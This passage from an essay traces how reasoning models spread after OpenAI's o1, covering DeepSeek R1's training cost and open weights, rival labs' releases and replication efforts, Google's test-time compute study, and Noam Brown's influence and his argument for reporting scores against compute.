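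DeepSeek's researchers had also published GRPO in early 2024, months before OpenAI announced o1, so DeepSeek seems to have reached the method independently. But o1 proved that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought would work at scale, which gave DeepSeek a result to aim for.

### Brown on DeepSeek and computing power

R1's apparent low cost caused more alarm than its method. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost about 17% of its market value on 27 January as investors wondered whether anyone would still need so many chips. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's additional training at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. Those figures cover computing time for the training itself, but not the earlier experiments, the staff or the purchase of the chips.

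Brown responded on X that algorithmic breakthroughs and scaling were complementary. An algorithmic breakthrough bends the curve that relates performance to compute, and scaling moves further along it. In another post, he rejected the idea that R1 had made compute less important. He said DeepSeek had shown that "you can get very powerful AI models with relatively little compute", but he had "no doubt" that more compute would have made its model even more powerful.

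Brown also commented on Stargate, a data-centre project announced in the same week as R1's release. OpenAI said in its announcement, reproduced in thezvi's *Stargate AI-1*, that the new company intended to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. Brown compared this, as a share of GDP, to the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project. He wrote that investment on this scale happens only when people have vetted the science carefully and expect it to be transformative, and he agreed that it was the right time. He praised OpenAI for making big bets on research it believed in.

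The comparison of size has held up. In April 2026 Epoch AI described the wider American data-centre boom as larger than either project at its peak. The claim about vetting is weaker, because large investments show that investors are confident, and confident investors have often been wrong. Brown also worked for the company that was to use the computing power.

Epoch AI's estimates support Brown's remark that R1 needed relatively little compute. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used 4×10²⁴ operations to train R1, and makes a speculative guess of 4×10²⁵ for o1, ten times as many. But both numbers mostly measure pretraining, so we can learn almost nothing about reasoning from them. Pretraining DeepSeek's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active at a time, took about 3.3×10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token. That is around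 four-fifths of the total for R1. Epoch's figure for o1 assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and that the later training used little compute by comparison.

The tenfold gap also doesn't support Brown's other claim, that more compute would have made R1 better. Taken alone, it might suggest the opposite, since o1 apparently used ten times the compute and did no better on AIME. Under Brown's distinction, this could happen if DeepSeek was on a better curve while OpenAI was further along its own. Seeing the effect of compute requires holding the method roughly fixed. R1-Zero kept improving as DeepSeek trained it for longer, and OpenAI improved on o1 with o3 by using more reinforcement learning. Both results are consistent with Brown's view.

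Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI a few months earlier, thought people surprised by R1 had forgotten that the "1" in o1 marked the beginning of a new approach, when matching the best model is cheapest. He expected both DeepSeek and OpenAI to get much more compute, and pointed out that if DeepSeek kept up by using more, this would only confirm that compute was essential. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the moment a "crossover point" at which several companies could temporarily produce good reasoning models.

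The costs are consistent with this account. R1's additional training cost $294,000, about 5% of the price of its base model, so a company that already had a good base model could afford similar training. Ord's calculation describes the same early stage. Brown, Brundage and Amodei all had professional reasons to defend large budgets or had recently worked somewhere that did. But their argument was about where the curve would go next, and R1's low price was weak evidence about that.

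### A recipe that others could use

After OpenAI showed that reasoning models were possible, DeepSeek showed other researchers how to build one. In the slides for his 2026 Stanford lecture, Brown presents OpenAI's results for o1 and o3, then uses GRPO to explain the training. On the next slide, he introduces R1-Zero as "GRPO scaled up" and notes that accuracy and response length increased together. Although Brown had helped build o1, the training method he could show students was DeepSeek's. The slides don't establish that o1 used GRPO, and OpenAI has never said that it did.

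Sun also told Nature's news team that almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another". That describes published research better than it describes work at the large laboratories, some of which were already developing reasoning models before R1 appeared. Google had released one with a visible chain of thought a few weeks earlier. R1 made a large difference to academics and smaller companies, who could repeat the training on their own models, try the same rewards in new subjects, or skip the reinforcement learning and distil R1.

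R1's open weights mattered apart from its recipe. People had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face by September 2025, more than any other open model there. Researchers could study its reasoning in full, and any company with enough hardware could run it without DeepSeek's permission. Several Chinese laboratories then released open weights too, according to Epoch AI. One was Baidu, which had been committed to keeping its models closed and cited DeepSeek as a reason for opening ERNIE 4.5.

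## How other laboratories followed, and how much they owed to Brown

By the end of February 2025, less than six months after OpenAI announced o1, five developers besides DeepSeek had released reasoning models. The table lists the first from each.

| Model | Developer | Released | What the developer disclosed about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ (preview) | Alibaba | 27 November 2024 | Almost nothing |
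| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | December 2024 | That the model had learned to write out its thinking, but no method |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | 20 January 2025 | A detailed paper on its reinforcement learning, data and infrastructure |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | That it used large-scale reinforcement learning, with few details |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | Few details |

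In *QwQ*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) called Alibaba's model "clearly inspired by" OpenAI's work on o1. He quotes the announcement, where Alibaba says that a model gets better at mathematics and programming "when given time to ponder, to question, and to reflect". That is the idea behind inference-time scaling, but it doesn't explain how to train such a model, and ETCentric's *Qwen with Questions* (2024) noted that Alibaba published no research paper with it. Alibaba said a little more in March 2025, after DeepSeek had published its training method. In the announcement of the finished model, which Willison quotes in *QwQ-32B* (2025), Alibaba credits reinforcement learning applied to strong pretrained models.

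In *Kimi k1.5*, Moonshot's Kimi Team (2025) wrote that earlier published work on reinforcement learning for language models had not produced competitive results, and then described its own method at length. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot used neither tree search nor a second network to predict rewards. Moonshot released its model and paper on the same day that DeepSeek released R1, so neither company can have taken the method from the other's paper, but both had already seen o1.

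Anthropic called Claude 3.7 Sonnet "the first hybrid reasoning model" because the same model could either answer at once or think at length. Maginative's *Anthropic Unveils Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* reported Anthropic's argument that people use one brain for both. Anthropic also discussed "serial and parallel test-time compute scaling", meaning longer chains of thought and more attempts, though it did not yet offer parallel attempts in its products. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* pointed out that in the top line of Anthropic's chart, a question counts as solved if any attempt is right. Methods that had to choose one answer scored lower. OpenAI had found the same gap between producing a right answer and recognising it when it entered o1 in a programming contest.

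### Attempts to copy o1 from outside

Academics started trying to reproduce o1 as soon as OpenAI announced it. A group based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published its attempts as the "O1 Replication Journey". For the first part, the researchers guessed that they would need to construct examples of a model making mistakes and recovering. They searched through a tree of possible solution steps and picked paths that went wrong before reaching the right answer. GPT-4 then added passages pointing out the errors, and the group trained a model on the result. The guess was reasonable, but R1-Zero later learned to backtrack without such examples.

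The second part of *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) took a much easier route. The group started with Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an open model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. They trained it first on competition solutions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to be longer and more detailed, then on tens of thousands of long solutions distilled from OpenAI's models. OpenAI hid the original chains of thought and showed users summaries instead. According to the survey *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), the group prompted o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, to expand these summaries.

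| Model | AIME 2024, problems solved | MATH, 500-question subset |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 of 30 | 85.5% |
| Distilled Qwen model | 13 of 30 | 87.2% |
| o1-mini | 21 of 30 | 90.0% |

Huang and colleagues announced that their model had surpassed o1-preview. On AIME it won by one problem, which could easily be luck, and it was far behind o1-mini, the model it had learned from. The group also warned that undisclosed distillation was already widespread, that a student model is limited by its teacher, and that researchers who rely on distillation may never learn how to build such a system.

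To encourage openness, the group scored seven replication projects out of 100 for transparency. It gave Skywork's model 0, Moonshot's k0-math 16, DeepSeek's preview of R1 20, and its own two papers 76 and 79. The group had a stake in these scores, and it also withheld some details of its distillation because of OpenAI's terms of use. The list is more useful as a record of the reaction to o1. All seven projects date from the ten weeks after the announcement, and five had "o1" in their names.

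### How o1 changed the agenda

The best evidence from inside the large companies is an anecdote that Brown told Latent Space. The researcher who thought the reasoning project was overrated had left for a competitor before o1 launched. According to Brown, the researcher's new colleagues were alarmed when o1 came out and "pivoted the whole research agenda" to focus on it. Brown named neither the researcher nor the laboratory, and he was giving a secondhand account of his own team's success.

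If the story is accurate, the competitor changed direction only when it saw a working model. It already employed someone who had seen the reasoning work from the inside, though that researcher was unimpressed and presumably bound by confidentiality. Brown had also been making the general argument in public for more than a year.

Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after the barrier that several runners broke soon after Roger Bannister first did. Once one laboratory succeeds at something, others learn that it is possible and put serious resources into it. Epoch AI gives o1 as an example, along with AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, although little information about it was public.

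Epoch AI doubts that this effect is enough for companies with a tenth of the computing power to keep up with the leaders. Even a company that knew exactly how to copy a new model would need perhaps three months for the training run, and in practice it also has to find out what works. Given those delays, the previews that followed o1 seem surprisingly early. DeepSeek and Moonshot released theirs within ten weeks and Alibaba within eleven. This is partly because adding reinforcement learning to an existing base model is much cheaper than training a new one. But these companies had probably also done much of the work already. DeepSeek certainly had, since it had published GRPO months earlier.

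### Whether it was coming anyway

The early dates could therefore also mean that several laboratories were heading towards reasoning models and OpenAI arrived first. Google was studying test-time compute before o1. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, released by Snell, Lee and colleagues in August 2024, examined how far extra thinking could replace a larger model. Snell did the work as an intern at Google DeepMind, where his three co-authors worked.

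The researchers tested two uses of extra computation on MATH problems, with a version of Google's PaLM 2. In one, the model revised its answer several times. In the other, it wrote many partial solutions while a second model scored each step, so a search could focus on the promising ones. They had to train models specially for both, because even strong language models were poor at checking and correcting their work.

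Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty by how often the model answered them correctly in 2,048 attempts. They expected revision to suit easier questions, where the first attempt is usually on the right track, and separate attempts or search to suit harder ones, which may need a different approach. Choosing the method by difficulty did as well as the standard technique, which is to generate many answers and keep the one with the best score, with about a quarter of the computation. That figure excludes the computation used to estimate difficulty.

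They then compared the smaller model with one about 14 times larger that answered without extra thinking, at equal total cost. Since the total includes pretraining, the comparison depends on how heavily people will use the model. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token, and answering takes about two. Suppose the larger model has M times as many parameters, both models see X tokens in pretraining, and the larger one produces Y tokens of answers over its lifetime. For the same total cost, the smaller model can use

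k = M + 3(M − 1)X/Y

times as many tokens on its answers. With M = 14, k is 53 if X and Y are equal. If Y is only a tenth of X, k rises to 404, and if Y is ten times X, it falls to about 18. A model that answers relatively few questions can afford to think about each for a long time, which is a precise version of Brown's point about price.

On easy and intermediate questions, the smaller model with extra thinking often beat the larger one. On the hardest questions, extra thinking made very little difference, and pretraining was the better use of computation. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) later extended the approach and reports that, with a search strategy fitted to the model and the question, a one-billion-parameter model outscored a 405-billion-parameter one on 500 MATH problems.

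So Google's researchers had measured the trade-off between model size and thinking time before they could have seen o1. Brown had been making a similar case since 2023 and could have influenced them, but Snell and colleagues introduce their question as a response to conflicting results in earlier research on language models. They lacked a way to solve the hardest questions. Their methods added searching and revising to a model from outside, while OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to do something similar within a single chain of thought. Google released its first reasoning model three months after OpenAI did, even though it already knew that test-time compute was valuable.

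Laboratories also had a reason to turn to reinforcement learning that was unrelated to thinking time. The Kimi Team opens its paper by saying that the amount of available data limits pretraining, and that a model that learns from rewards can in effect generate more. Many of Brown's colleagues at OpenAI had the same motive. R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training even though it wasn't rewarded for length, so a laboratory that started out worried about data could have ended up with a model that thinks for a long time without accepting Brown's argument.

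The third common cause was better base models. Brown told Latent Space that reasoning models "could have happened earlier", but that the same approach would have gained almost nothing on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Together, the remarks suggest that base models became good enough at some point between GPT-2 and late 2023, when Brown found OpenAI's results conclusive. The podcast's hosts put that point at GPT-4, but admit that nobody has tested this. Brown does not think better base models were enough on their own, since the team also needed several rounds of trial and error. But by 2024 several companies had base models about as good as GPT-4, so they all became able to build reasoning models at roughly the same time, and one would expect a cluster of releases even if nobody had copied anyone.

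The exceptions help separate the two explanations. Willison (2025) observed in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* that, as of February, Mistral and Meta's Llama were the only big model families still without an official reasoning model. Meta had strong base models, plenty of computing power and the same shortage of text as everyone else, so those conditions were not enough to produce a reasoning model on any particular schedule. Someone also had to make it a priority. The anecdote about the pivot suggests that o1 prompted that decision at one laboratory or more. Because much of the groundwork already existed, o1 probably brought the other models forward by months rather than many years.

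By mid-2025, OpenAI's competitors were doing more than catching up. In July, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Brown congratulated Google DeepMind on X and said its approach differed somewhat from OpenAI's, which he took as a sign that many research directions were still open.

### What others credit Brown with

Latent Space and Patel both described Brown generously when they introduced him as a guest. Latent Space called him one of the world's leading researchers on reasoning. Patel said he was among the first to see that reasoning models offer a look into the future, because a model given a great deal of test-time compute can already do what later models will do with less. Neither said that Brown had changed what another laboratory did.

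Brown's reputation also exceeds what he claims for himself. Latent Space's hosts wrote that they were surprised that Sutskever had persuaded Brown that reasoning models were within reach, "instead of the other way around". In the interview published by The Transcript Desk, interviewer Francois Chaubard named a school of thought after Brown and defined it as predicting text plus learning from problems whose answers are easy to check. Brown replied that this left out inference compute, the part he has argued for most.

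Accounts that focus on the technology tend to credit organisations or models. Epoch AI lists reasoning models among the innovations that came from OpenAI and Google. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that o1 pioneered the approach. Huang and colleagues cite Snell and colleagues on inference-time scaling and present OpenAI's o1 models as the demonstration that it works.

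Citations are an imperfect guide to Brown's influence, because he made most of his case on podcasts and in Twitter threads, which academics cite less readily than papers. People may also have absorbed the argument without remembering where they heard it. Still, if his public arguments alone had led a laboratory to pursue inference-time scaling, one might expect a researcher there to say so, or a project begun between his July 2023 thread and the launch of o1 to refer to the thread. There is no good example of either. Meta, Brown's former employer, was among the last large developers to release a reasoning model, but this is only weak evidence against his influence, since he had left by then and a large company does not act on every researcher's advice.

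### The campaign over evaluation

Brown thinks the field still underestimates test-time compute. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, he argued that single test scores hide both what models can do and trends that matter for safety. He told Chaubard that a single number stopped being adequate once chain-of-thought prompting could raise a model's score, and was clearly inadequate once reasoning models appeared. He wants developers to publish a curve of performance against compute, time or cost instead.

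The problem is most serious for safety. Large developers' frameworks require stronger safeguards once a model can help with, say, a biological or cyber attack. Brown says in his Stanford slides that tests for these dangers typically use less than $100 of inference, whereas a determined state could easily spend $10 million. A model that stays below the danger threshold at the first budget might cross it at the second. He proposes measuring performance at affordable budgets and extrapolating to larger ones. He also expects prices to fall quickly, so that a capability costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year, and he sees expensive tests as a way to gain time to prepare.

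A projection assumes that the curve will keep its shape. Tillman's work gives a reason to doubt this, because performance may flatten once a model thinks for longer than it did in training. Brown acknowledges a related difficulty in his slides. If models eventually work for months at a time, the only way to be sure what they will do after a month is to run them for that long.

Some organisations report results the way Brown recommends. He singles out ARC Prize, which moved quickly to plotting scores against compute or cost. OpenAI did so in the o1 announcement, and Anthropic plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results against the number of attempts. Huang and colleagues proposed measuring accuracy against the average number of tokens in November 2024. Most of these examples predate Brown's campaign, so they show that the idea was already available but not that he spread it.

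Laboratories still usually launch a model with a table that gives one number per test. Brown told Chaubard that he finds it "kind of silly that we're still doing this" and that the practice continues because people expect it. His "we" seems to include OpenAI.
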